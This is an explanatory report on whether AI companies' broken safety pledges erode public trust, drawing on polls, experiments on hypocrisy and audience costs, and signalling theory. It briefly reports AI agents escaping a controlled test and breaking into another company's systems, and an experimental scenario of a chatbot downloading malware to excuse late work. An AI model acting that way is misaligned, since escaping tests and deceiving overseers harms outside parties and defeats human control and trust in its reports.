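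Privacy comes up in almost every survey. In Pew's February poll, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In a survey for Australia's privacy regulator, reported in 2026 by ACS, the country's computing society, 87% of respondents were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier. Only 4% thought AI companies were worthy of their trust, compared with 3% for social media companies. Such low trust in both industries is unlikely to depend on what either promised about dangerous models.

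Party politics explains the American figures better than broken pledges do. Distrust grew among Democrats while Republicans became more confident over the same eighteen months, and broken pledges don't readily explain the Republican shift. The change of president in January 2025, and the closeness of several technology executives to the new one, would account for both trends. In the June 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project, 70% of voters thought the executives of big technology companies were simply trying to appeal to Donald Trump. This explanation is weaker outside the United States. In Britain, YouGov found that opinion of AI companies differed little between supporters of different parties.

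Security incidents and public warnings about AI could also reduce trust, either by making the companies look incompetent or simply by making AI seem more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. Reuters mentioned the episode in its account of the September poll, along with the resignation that month of an Anthropic researcher over the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise connects its timing to a week of public warnings.

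Broken pledges could also have reduced trust, alone or combined with these other causes. A person might forgive a company for weakening its safety policy until its AI agents hack somebody. But a poll that measures only overall trust can't show how much each cause affected it.

### What the dates allow

On 24 February 2026, in the best-known withdrawal of a safety pledge so far, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development with a weaker one. Pew had finished its interviews the day before, so its February figure cannot reflect any reaction to the change. Readers may easily think it does, because Pew published the results in June.

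Pew's August 2024 survey is also an awkward baseline because it came three months after Fortune reported that OpenAI had not provided the computing power it pledged. If the report reduced confidence in AI companies, the 2024 figure would already reflect that loss, and comparing it with the 2026 figure would not reveal it.

The table sets the main polls against two events: Anthropic's withdrawal and the July hacking incident.

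| Poll | Interviews | Anthropic's withdrawal, 24 February 2026 | OpenAI hacking incident, July 2026 | Earlier result on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Too early | Too early | August 2024 |
| Veleonis (co/efficient) | 2–4 May 2026 | After | Too early | None published |
| Roy Morgan | Average of the year to June 2026 | Mostly before | Too early | Every quarter |
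| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 September 2026 | After | After | None reported for the 73% |
| TechRadar (YouGov, Britain) | Autumn 2026 | After | After | January 2025, with different wording |

Of these series, only Roy Morgan's has readings from both before and after Anthropic's withdrawal, but its published trend is for OpenAI. It also averages over twelve months, which blurs the effect of any single week. Roy Morgan's data show that distrust of OpenAI was rising in Australia well before the hacking incident, so the incident did not start the rise.

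Morning Consult, an American polling company, has a more suitable series. It asks people every day whether they trust a brand to do the right thing. According to *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling covers dozens of AI brands in more than 40 countries, with between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand in each country. Monthly figures for Anthropic and its competitors from before and after 24 February would be the best existing check on whether the withdrawal reduced public trust in Anthropic. At 700 interviews a month, though, a change of less than about five points could be due to chance. The daily question also doesn't measure what people have heard, so it would be easier to use the figures to date a fall in trust than to explain it.

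### How people can use AI more and trust it less

Distrust of AI companies can grow even as more people use their products, though the companies sometimes cite growing use as evidence of public trust. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, but Pew changed the wording of the question in between. About 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT, and Roy Morgan observes that distrust of OpenAI rose as they adopted it.

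These facts are compatible because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe can see whether the answer is roughly right without trusting the company's safety promises. Many users don't even believe the answers. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% a year earlier. Some have little choice, since 38% of employed Americans told Pew that they use chatbots for work tasks. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that the public is broadly negative about AI but expects to use it anyway.

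Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Among Americans who don't use them, 54% told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same of concern about inaccurate answers. Pew did not list the companies' conduct as a possible reason, so it is unclear how many people avoid chatbots because of it.

In Britain, YouGov found that 41% of people who use AI every day viewed AI companies favourably and 34% unfavourably, while 76% of people who never use it viewed them unfavourably. If using AI makes people like the companies, growing use should have improved their reputation, though other causes may have outweighed this effect. But people who already liked the companies may have been the first to use AI every day, in which case the figures don't show how use affects trust.

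Age differences point towards the second explanation, at least in the United States. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those over 50. Alberto also cites a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, published in April 2026. Their use of AI had held steady over a year, but excitement among daily users had fallen by 18 points.

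### A study that could settle it

A pollster would need to interview the same people before and after a company broke or withdrew a pledge. Comparing each person's answers would largely remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as party or general suspicion of business. A single poll taken afterwards is not enough, because people who already distrust a company are probably more likely to read about its broken promises. The poll would then show less trust among people who knew about the broken promises, even if the news had changed nobody's mind.

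The question should name a company and say what people would trust it to do, such as keep its public promises about safety. After the event, the pollster would ask what respondents had heard about the company, first in their own words and then from a list. The list should include an invented pledge, because some people claim to have heard of whatever they are asked about.

The pollster could then subtract the effect of other causes. Suppose confidence in the company falls by 12 points among people who had heard about the breach and by 4 points among people who had not. The 4 points presumably reflect jobs, electricity bills and everything else that month, which leaves 8. But people who follow AI news will also have heard more about hacking and layoffs, so the pollster makes the same comparison for a competitor that kept its pledges. If confidence in the competitor fell by 3 points more among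 people who had heard about the breach, the breach itself could explain the remaining 5 points or so.

Even this method would understate the harm if a breach made people distrust the whole industry, because subtracting the competitor's loss of trust would remove part of the breach's effect. The study would also need a large sample. In a panel of 5,000 where 5% had heard the news, the result would depend on 250 people, enough to detect a fall of 20 points but perhaps not one of 5.

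Existing survey methods are enough for this. Everyone in Pew's February sample belongs to a standing panel that Pew interviews repeatedly. The first interviews have to take place before a promise is broken, which is difficult to arrange because companies don't announce in advance when they will break one. A pollster could ask people now what they expect of the six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, and ask the same people again if one of the companies breaks its commitments.

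## Does a broken promise cause distrust, and does it spread to other companies?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a broken pledge, which polls taken years apart can't do. A researcher divides people into groups at random, tells only some of them about a broken promise, and compares their opinions afterwards. In experiments on companies and on American presidents, people have mostly thought worse of someone who broke a promise than of someone who did the same thing without having promised otherwise. This effect is less certain for promises of restraint, the strongest kind that AI companies have made, and a good explanation can remove much of it. There is fairly good evidence that people generalise from one AI system to another, but much less that they generalise from one AI company to another.

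No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI developer breaks a safety pledge. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey on how far people trust AI companies, whether they trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and whether they trust an AI's creators to control all its versions. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who had just read about a broken pledge. The paper averages the answers into one score, but it would be better to keep them separate. A broken pledge should mostly affect the answer about profits, which concerns integrity, and might not affect the answer about control, which concerns ability.

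### Companies that say one thing and do another

Marketing researchers have long studied a similar problem, because companies often publish statements about the environment or their workers and then act against them. In *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) tested whether the order of the statement and the conduct matters. Some people learned of a company's statement on social responsibility and then of conduct that contradicted it, while others learned of the conduct first. Both groups saw the company as hypocritical, but people saw it as more hypocritical when the statement came first.

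A broken AI pledge follows the less favourable order, because the company makes the promise first and breaks it later. The reverse order also occurs in AI, for example when a company has a security failure and then publishes a new safety policy. On this evidence, people would find that policy somewhat hypocritical too, but less so than if the company had published it before the failure.

Wagner, Korschun and Troebs argue in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* that people come to see a company as hypocritical either because it uses deceptive practices or merely because it behaves inconsistently. If they are right, a developer that openly withdraws a pledge could still look hypocritical, even though it avoids the charge of deception.

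Being unable to keep a pledge may not be much of a defence either. A later series of six experiments compared companies that fell short of their own goals with companies whose actions suggested a contrary motive, such as pledging to address climate change while lobbying against environmental regulation. People saw both kinds of company as hypocritical, and both provoked harsh posts on social media. These experiments suggest that when a company tries and fails to meet a goal, people doubt its integrity as well as its ability, at least if the company had announced the goal itself. In theory, such a failure should make them doubt only its ability.

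### Why an experiment needs a company that promised nothing

If people trust a developer less after reading that it promised outside testing and then released a model without any, the broken promise might be the reason, or they might simply dislike untested models. An experimenter can separate these explanations by adding a group that reads about a company that released the same untested model but had made no promise.

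In a hypothetical experiment, people give a developer an average trust score of 60 if it tests its model without having promised to, 45 if it skips the tests without having promised them, and 37 if it skips them after promising. Of the 23-point drop, 15 points are a reaction to the missing tests and only 8 to the broken promise. An experimenter who left out the middle group would blame the broken promise for all 23.

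A careful design also includes a company that promised and kept its word, because making a promise can change people's opinions by itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that when leaders threaten war and then back down, the public can punish them for having threatened force at all, as well as for being inconsistent. Similarly, an investor who disliked a company's pledge to pause from the start might have a low opinion of the company after it drops the pledge, but not because of the breach.

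For a doctoral dissertation, Ginder ran an online experiment with a national sample of 559 consumers. The invented companies either spoke about a cause and acted on it, acted without speaking, spoke without acting, or did neither. The causes were the environment, labour conditions and the inclusion of LGBT people. Participants were more inclined to think a company was motivated by its own convictions if it had acted, whether or not it had spoken, and more inclined to suspect outside motives if it had spoken, whether or not it had acted. Believing in a company's convictions made people think it more sincere and less hypocritical.

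This suggests that a company loses some trust even when it keeps a promise, because publicising good conduct makes people suspicious of its motives. An AI developer could therefore get less credit for testing it had pledged to do than for testing it did without a pledge. This argument has limited application to AI developers, though, because outsiders usually can't know about their testing unless they announce it.

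### Presidents who back down

The largest body of experiments on broken public commitments concerns foreign policy. Political scientists have long wondered why one government should believe another's threats, since threats are easy to make. One answer is that a leader who backs down from a public threat will lose support at home, a loss they call an audience cost. If everyone expects that loss, the threat becomes more believable. The theory depends on voters disliking inconsistency. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that they do, using experiments embedded in opinion surveys.

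In Tomz's experiment, a president who made a threat and didn't carry it out had an approval rating 16 points lower than one who had stayed out from the start. This figure comes from *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), in which Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the experiment and added an extension that is much more useful for thinking about AI pledges. They pointed out that if people care about consistency, they should also punish a president who promises *not* to act and then acts.

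They recruited 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Every participant read that one country had invaded another. In some versions the president announced that the United States would send forces if the attack continued, and in others that it would stay out. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. Some participants who read that the president had changed course also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. The table shows the share of each group that approved of how the president handled the situation.

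| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

In the first two rows the president does nothing and only the earlier statement differs, so views about the war itself can't explain the 22-point gap in approval. In the last two rows the president sends troops either way, and breaking a promise to stay out lowers approval by 12 points. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 30 points for an abandoned threat and from 4 to 19 for a broken promise to stay out.

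The president makes a public statement in every row, so the 22 points might include a reward for keeping one's word as well as a penalty for breaking it. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a silent president who later used force might provoke a different response. For an AI company, silence is the realistic alternative to making a pledge, and the experiment doesn't show whether breaking a promise leaves a company worse off than never making one.

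Other researchers doubt that consistency is the right explanation. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) asks whether audiences care more about leaders keeping their word or about the policy itself. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence for the theory and argues that earlier survey scenarios mixed up different reasons for disapproval. A president who threatens and then retreats may look incompetent or too fond of threats, as well as inconsistent. Levy and colleagues did find that backing down from a threat raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, compared with only 8 for breaking a promise to stay out.

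### Promises of restraint

The most important AI pledges are promises of restraint. A developer that promises not to release a model above a certain level of danger, and then releases one, resembles the president who promised to stay out and then sent troops. The evidence that breaking a promise reduces support is weakest for this kind of promise. When other researchers repeated the experiment in July and August 2021, they again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but people were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had behaved consistently.

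One experiment found a moderate penalty, but a repeat found none. The later researchers suggest that the results might differ because of the times or the context, or because earlier work overstated how much people care about consistency. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to apply the 22 points for an abandoned threat to an AI company that abandons a pause.

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons, both relevant to AI, why people might judge broken promises of restraint less harshly. One is that people excuse the reversal by assuming it was based on new information. Among participants who read nothing about new information, those whose president broke a promise to stay out were 8 points more likely to assume that there had been some. People may similarly assume that an AI company that drops a promise to hold back has learned something new.

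The other reason is wording. In the experiment, the threat was to send troops if the attack continued, while the promise to stay out had no stated conditions. Levy and colleagues think that people probably read it as a promise to stay out *for now*, so a president who later went in had not clearly broken it. They didn't test this, but it would mean that concrete promises are riskier to break than vague ones. A frontier safety framework that ties a specific safeguard to a specific capability is worded more like the threat, while a general promise to develop AI responsibly is more like the promise to stay out. Companies would then have a reason to keep their promises vague, even though outsiders need specific ones.

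Approval is only a rough substitute for trust. Participants in the experiment also answered a more relevant question, whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. When the president broke a promise to stay out, the share who thought this unlikely rose by more than 30 percentage points, about as much as when the president abandoned a threat. People therefore thought breaking a promise of restraint did little harm to the president's reputation for competence but made the next promise much less believable. If the same holds for AI, a company that drops a pledge could remain fairly well liked while fewer people believe its next one. However, participants were guessing what foreign governments would believe, not saying whether they would believe the president again themselves.

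### Whether a good reason excuses a broken promise

A president who abandoned a threat after receiving new information got 65% approval, compared with 51% for one who had said the United States would stay out and did so, perhaps because backing down on expert advice looks prudent. But Levy and colleagues note that a similar 2012 study by Levendusky and Horowitz found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. In that study, 39% approved of a president who backed down after new information, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. It is therefore safer to conclude that a good reason removes the penalty for backing down than that it makes a president more popular than one who stayed out.

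For the broken promise of restraint, new information raised approval from 41% to 51%, statistically indistinguishable from the 53% for a president who announced the intervention and carried it out. It improved credibility less. Even people who accepted the reason for breaking this promise largely doubted that others would believe America's future promises. Their doubt is perhaps sensible, because a promise that is broken whenever circumstances change is less useful to someone relying on it, however good the reasons.

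The "new information" in the main experiment combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues separated the two and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. An AI company might similarly reduce its penalty by saying that its own tests had shown a danger to be smaller than it feared. However, participants read as fact that the president had received the information, while a company's explanation is a claim by an interested party about tests that outsiders usually can't repeat.

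Some evidence suggests that a leader's bare assertion works as well. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment, run during the 2016 presidential transition, that varied whether the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Both named presidents could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this from him. People might well accept a similar justification from an AI company they don't much like.

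But the excuse in these experiments always appeals to the audience's own interests. The president backs down because war would be bad for Americans, and the respondents are Americans. AI companies more often say that their competitors won't stop, so stopping alone would achieve nothing. Some people would accept this as a reason that serves the public, because it keeps a careful developer at the front, while others would think the company was protecting its market share. None of the experiments included an excuse of this kind. They also don't measure recovery over time, which experiments on restoring trust address more directly.

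### From one AI system to another

Spillover is a change in trust in one organisation caused by the conduct of another. If it is strong, a company that breaks its pledge also reduces trust in competitors that kept theirs, and every company has less reason to be careful, because it will lose trust over the others' failures anyway.

People seem to generalise from one AI system to the next. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about governments that use algorithms to decide on benefits. In one experiment, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by the state of Kentucky was to make similar mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7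 (likely), and the second group did the same for a Kentucky state employee. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee.

A gap of half a point is modest, but it appeared repeatedly and was closer to a full point in several of the other experiments. It also appeared among people who worked in technology and people who did well on a test of AI knowledge. Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how alike people think algorithms are. Participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as much more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and that difference statistically accounted for most of the gap.

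To test the explanation, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and shared few similarities. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. In another experiment, telling participants that a human official would make the final decision had a similar effect. An AI developer might hope to protect itself by persuading people that its models or safeguards are unlike those of a competitor in trouble. But the experimenters presented the difference as a fact that participants had no reason to doubt, whereas a company has an obvious interest in claiming to be different.

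The 13 experiments share a weakness, which is that they compare a failed algorithm with a failed person but include no group that read about no failure. People might have expected more mistakes from Kentucky's algorithm even if they had never heard about Arkansas. The test with different contractors makes this less likely, since a general dislike of algorithms shouldn't disappear when people learn that algorithms vary. But the problem is serious for the experiment on trust. After reading about a failure in one police department's system for preventing child abuse, 200 participants rated their trust in another department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. This big difference may largely be due to people not wanting an algorithm to do this job.

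*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison without wrongdoing. In the study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and continued working. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do so.

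After the misconduct, people rated the offending chatbot 1.9 points worse on a seven-point scale and chatbot assistants in general 1.2 points worse, so the effect on chatbots in general was more than half as large. Ratings of human assistants in general also worsened, by 0.8 points, and the difference from chatbots in general could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. Here the misconduct harmed people's view of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

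These experiments fit OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 much better than they fit a broken pledge. In that incident, AI agents did something harmful, and someone who concluded that AI agents are dangerous would naturally include Anthropic's and Google's. When a company breaks a pledge, the wrongdoers are people. Another limitation is that Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of AI systems rather than trust in the companies that make them, although they expect that such judgements could reduce trust.

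### From one company to another

Longoni and colleagues ran one experiment that bears directly on companies. They told 299 people about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and blamed an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). The difference between people and brands was not statistically significant. Participants mostly said that people had made the decisions in the brand's case.

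So distrust caused by a broken pledge should spread less than distrust caused by a malfunctioning model, because people can see that executives, not software, decided to break it. The company that broke the pledge may suffer more, however. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. Together, these results suggest that a broken pledge mainly damages trust in the company that broke it, while a rogue AI agent damages trust in the whole industry. This is an inference from separate experiments, and the brand experiment didn't include a group that hadn't read about a scandal, so it can't show whether any distrust reached the second brand.

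Distrust should also spread more when the company that broke its promise is typical of its industry. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Roehm and Tybout, which found that a scandal spills over if either the company or the thing the scandal concerns is typical of the industry. Bad meat at Burger King lowered people's opinion of Wendy's, because both sell hamburgers. OpenAI is a very typical AI developer, and many people probably know the industry mainly through ChatGPT, so a broken pledge at OpenAI might harm its rivals more than the same breach at Mistral would.

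People can group companies in different ways, and the grouping affects which rivals gain from a scandal. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. A buyer who blamed Volkswagen could turn to BMW, a buyer who blamed German carmakers would more likely turn to Toyota, and a buyer who blamed diesel engines could still buy a petrol Volkswagen. With AI, the public already seems to distinguish the older technology companies from the newer AI developers, which did much worse in the co/efficient poll. If so, Google would be better placed than Anthropic to gain from OpenAI's troubles, even though all three make the same sort of model.

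Signing the same pledge may strengthen the link between companies. The American chemical industry adopted a common safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A joint programme can show that its members are more careful than outsiders. It also gives people a reason to judge the members together, so when one ignores the rules, the others' signatures look less meaningful. The AI companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments face the same risk. People might come to distrust voluntary AI pledges in general as much as the companies that signed them.

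A rival seems most likely to gain from a broken promise when people can see that it acts differently on the issue the promise covered. Suppose one developer skips the outside testing it promised. A competitor looks better by comparison if it lets a known institute test its models and publish the results. If the competitor only says that it tests, people have no particular reason to think it is any different.

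A rival can also gain customers without gaining trust. Customers who leave one AI company but still want a chatbot have to choose another, whereas trust can fall in all the companies at once. A person can lose faith in OpenAI and switch to Claude while also trusting Anthropic a little less than before. A rival's sales after another company's scandal could therefore be quite misleading about whether distrust had spread.

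### How far the results apply to AI pledges

The experiments are best read as estimates of how a breach affects people who know about it. Unlike most of the public, every participant learned of the breach, from a few plain sentences, and answered questions about it minutes later. Lawmakers who deal with AI, journalists who cover it and the companies' own employees are more like the participants in this respect, but they know far more about the companies and already have stronger views of them.

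A company that starts with little public trust has less of it to lose. About half of the participants approved of a president who kept to a stated course, so approval had plenty of room to fall. Far fewer Americans have much confidence in how companies use AI, according to Pew. Among the many who have little or none, a broken pledge would more likely confirm their opinion than change it. It could do more damage among the few who believed the promise.

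Audience cost theory relies on the public's ability to vote a president out, because a leader who expects to lose support has a reason not to bluff. The public can't remove the head of an AI company, so even if people dislike a broken AI pledge as much as a broken presidential one, the company has less to fear from them. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how people would feel about a broken pledge, but little evidence about whether those feelings would deter a company from breaking one.

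The breaches in the experiments were also unmistakable, since the president said that troops would go and they didn't. Longoni and colleagues likewise used only indisputable errors, and they leave open what happens when an error is disputable. Mistral's missed Seoul deadline is almost as clear a breach, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI broke its loosely worded promise of a fifth of its computing power.

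## How do outsiders judge a pledge they cannot check?

Most AI pledges are harder to check than a deadline. When a developer promises to guard its model weights, or to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous, only its own staff can see whether it does. Economists have studied problems like this since the 1970s. In their models, a sensible listener ignores a promise that an insincere company could make as easily as a sincere one, and looks for conduct that would not be worthwhile for an insincere company. The few surveys and experiments on AI suggest that people judge pledges similarly, giving more credit to outside audits and legal duties than to a company's own assurances. But audits have a credibility problem too, because the company often pays the auditor and influences what it sees.

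### When talk is cheap

The Seoul signatories promised not to release a model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. Only the developer knows how its model did in testing, so outsiders have to take its word that a new model is below the threshold, even though it wants to sell that model. The developer's assurance is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

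Statements that listeners can't check can sometimes still inform them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed speaker and a listener who has to act on what the speaker reports. It shows that when their interests differ somewhat, the speaker can credibly report only a rough category, not an exact value. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn.

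Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the value. The public wants precautions that match the danger, but the developer wants them 10 points lower because precautions cost it money. If people believed the developer's exact figures, it would report 50 for a model at 60, so people can't take them at face value.

The developer can still credibly call a model "low risk" or "high risk", as long as everyone understands that "low" means anything up to 70. People who hear "low" assume the average for that range, 35, and people who hear "high" assume 85. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the labels. Developers with safer models prefer to say "low" and those with more dangerous models prefer to say "high", so none of them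 has a reason to lie. But "low risk" covers 70% of all models, which makes it weak reassurance. If the developer wanted precautions 25 points below the risk, it would call every model low risk and people would learn nothing from the label.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but reveals nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The interests of an AI developer and the public partly overlap, since the developer doesn't want a catastrophe either.

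A promise about future conduct is worse evidence than a report about a model. Outsiders can't tell from a signature alone whether a developer intends to keep its pledge, because a developer that doesn't intend to keep it also wants to be believed and can sign just as easily.

Lying usually carries some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where lying has no direct consequences for the speaker, and communication in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie. The paper studies the cases in between, and AI companies belong there. A developer that lied about its test results would risk a leak by an employee or a lawsuit from investors. Outsiders can therefore put more weight on what a company says it has done than on what it says it will do, because it is very hard to prove afterwards that a company never meant to keep a promise.

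### Promises that are expensive to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how people can communicate when nobody has a reason to take their word. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. Spence showed that education identifies the more productive applicants only if they can get it with less money or effort than the others. If everyone needed the same money and effort, everyone would get the same amount of education.

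In Michael Spence's job-market example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets the education keeps 1.25 after its cost, which is more than the wage of 1 without it. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5, and so is better off without it. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

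The same reasoning applies to a developer that promises outside experts thirty days with every new model before release. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million per model and that each day of delay costs a careless developer $5 million. A careful developer loses only $2.5 million a day, because it would have spent half of that time testing anyway. Thirty days then cost the careless developer $150 million, more than the reputation is worth, and the careful one $75 million. Any delay between 20 and 40 days would be worthwhile only for the careful developer, so outsiders could tell the two apart. A ten-day delay would cost the careless developer only $50 million, so it would have reason to make the promise too.

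A costly signal helps outsiders identify careful companies when it costs careless ones more, a difference people often overlook when they apply the term to any expensive gesture. A $50 million donation to safety research costs both kinds of company the same, so outsiders mostly learn that the donor has the money, and little about how careful it is.

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which describes four kinds of cost. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment it would suffer for breaking, such as a promise to test its models. Sunk costs are those it bears from the start, for example by building testing facilities. Installment costs are those it agrees to bear in future, for example by submitting to continuing verification or accounting for how it uses its chips. Reducible costs are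 upfront costs that the company can offset later, depending on what it does, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Most AI pledges give outsiders reason to trust a company only if someone would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Conduct can be more convincing. Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until a competitor had released a similarly capable product, and CSET's researchers interpreted the delay as a costly signal that the company would not rush. Waiting would have been harder for a company desperate to be first. But outsiders could not tell how much revenue Anthropic lost by waiting, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

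A cost that deters imitators today may not deter them later. If a reputation for care were worth $200 million in the example above, the careless developer would also wait thirty days. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a similar difficulty the power shift problem. The paper asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had an overwhelming advantage and then break its word, because the gains would far outweigh the damage to its reputation. A developer close to an extremely profitable model faces the same temptation. Promises to pause are meant for that moment, so they need a larger cost behind them than promises about routine testing.

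Signalling can also leave sincere people worse off. If Spence's workers were split evenly between the two kinds and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the more productive workers end up with 1.25 and the others with 1. Careful AI developers may similarly resent the great expense of proving their care. But they are somewhat better off than Spence's workers, because thirty days of outside testing may find a real fault.

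### What silence reveals

Companies can also let outsiders see evidence, and in one economic model even sellers who are free to stay silent reveal the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes of apples who may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number.

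Suppose everyone knows a developer has run ten safety tests on its new model. If the developer announces that the model passed "at least six", people should assume it failed four. If the developer publishes nothing, they should assume the model failed all ten. Any developer with a better result would then want to publish it, so there would be little need for a pledge to publish results.

AI companies don't behave this way, and the theory helps explain why. Grossman assumed that buyers can verify a statement afterwards at almost no cost. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman and a buyer. He found that "extreme skepticism" towards missing information makes sense if communication is costless and the buyer can tell when the salesman has withheld something. A developer that described in detail how it guards its model weights might help a thief, so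 its communication isn't costless. Outsiders also can't always detect withholding, because they often don't know which tests a company has run.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the argument for full disclosure fails when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker has the information. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model can copy itself, the model may have done badly when tested, or the developer may never have tested it. A developer that expects an embarrassing result even has a reason not to run the test.

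A company's silence is sometimes a bad sign, and how bad depends on what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have good reason to be secretive about model weights, but think companies could probably publish somewhat more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security.

A pledge can make a company's silence more informative by specifying what it should publish and when. If a company promises to publish a report on ten named tests by 1 March, anyone can notice that it has withheld the report, as with Mistral's missing Seoul framework. A promise to "be transparent" gives outsiders no particular document or date to check.

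### How much one breach should change people's minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much outsiders' trust in a developer depends on whether they can see what it does. In this example, half of all developers are committed to their pledges and keep a certain demanding one 90% of the time. The other half are opportunistic and keep it 30% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know which kind a developer is starts with a 50% belief that it is committed, or odds of 1 to 1.

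Bayes' rule gives the odds after each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence from a committed developer ÷ chance of this evidence from an opportunistic developer)

Suppose first that conduct is visible, and that committed developers break the pledge 10% of the time and opportunistic ones 70%. If outsiders start with even odds that a developer is committed, a breach multiplies those odds by 10/70, lowering them to 1 to 7 (12.5%). Each kept pledge then multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3. They rise to 3 to 7 (30%) after one kept pledge and 9 to 7 (56%) after two, so two kept pledges are enough to make up for one breach.

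Now suppose outsiders see only what the developer announces. Committed developers never lie, but opportunistic developers claim to have complied in 80% of the cases where they didn't. Opportunistic developers comply 30% of the time, so they claim compliance 86% of the time (30% plus 80% of the other 70%). Committed developers claim compliance 90% of the time, which is hardly different.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if committed | Chance if opportunistic | Belief in commitment, starting from 50% |
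|---|---|---|---|
| Developer visibly kept the pledge | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Developer visibly broke the pledge | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Developer claims that it complied | 90% | 86% | 51% |
| Developer admits a breach | 10% | 14% | 42% |

Almost every developer claims to have kept its pledge, so the claim barely changes how much outsiders trust it. Admitting a breach does fairly little damage to that trust, because committed developers always admit their breaches and opportunistic ones usually don't.

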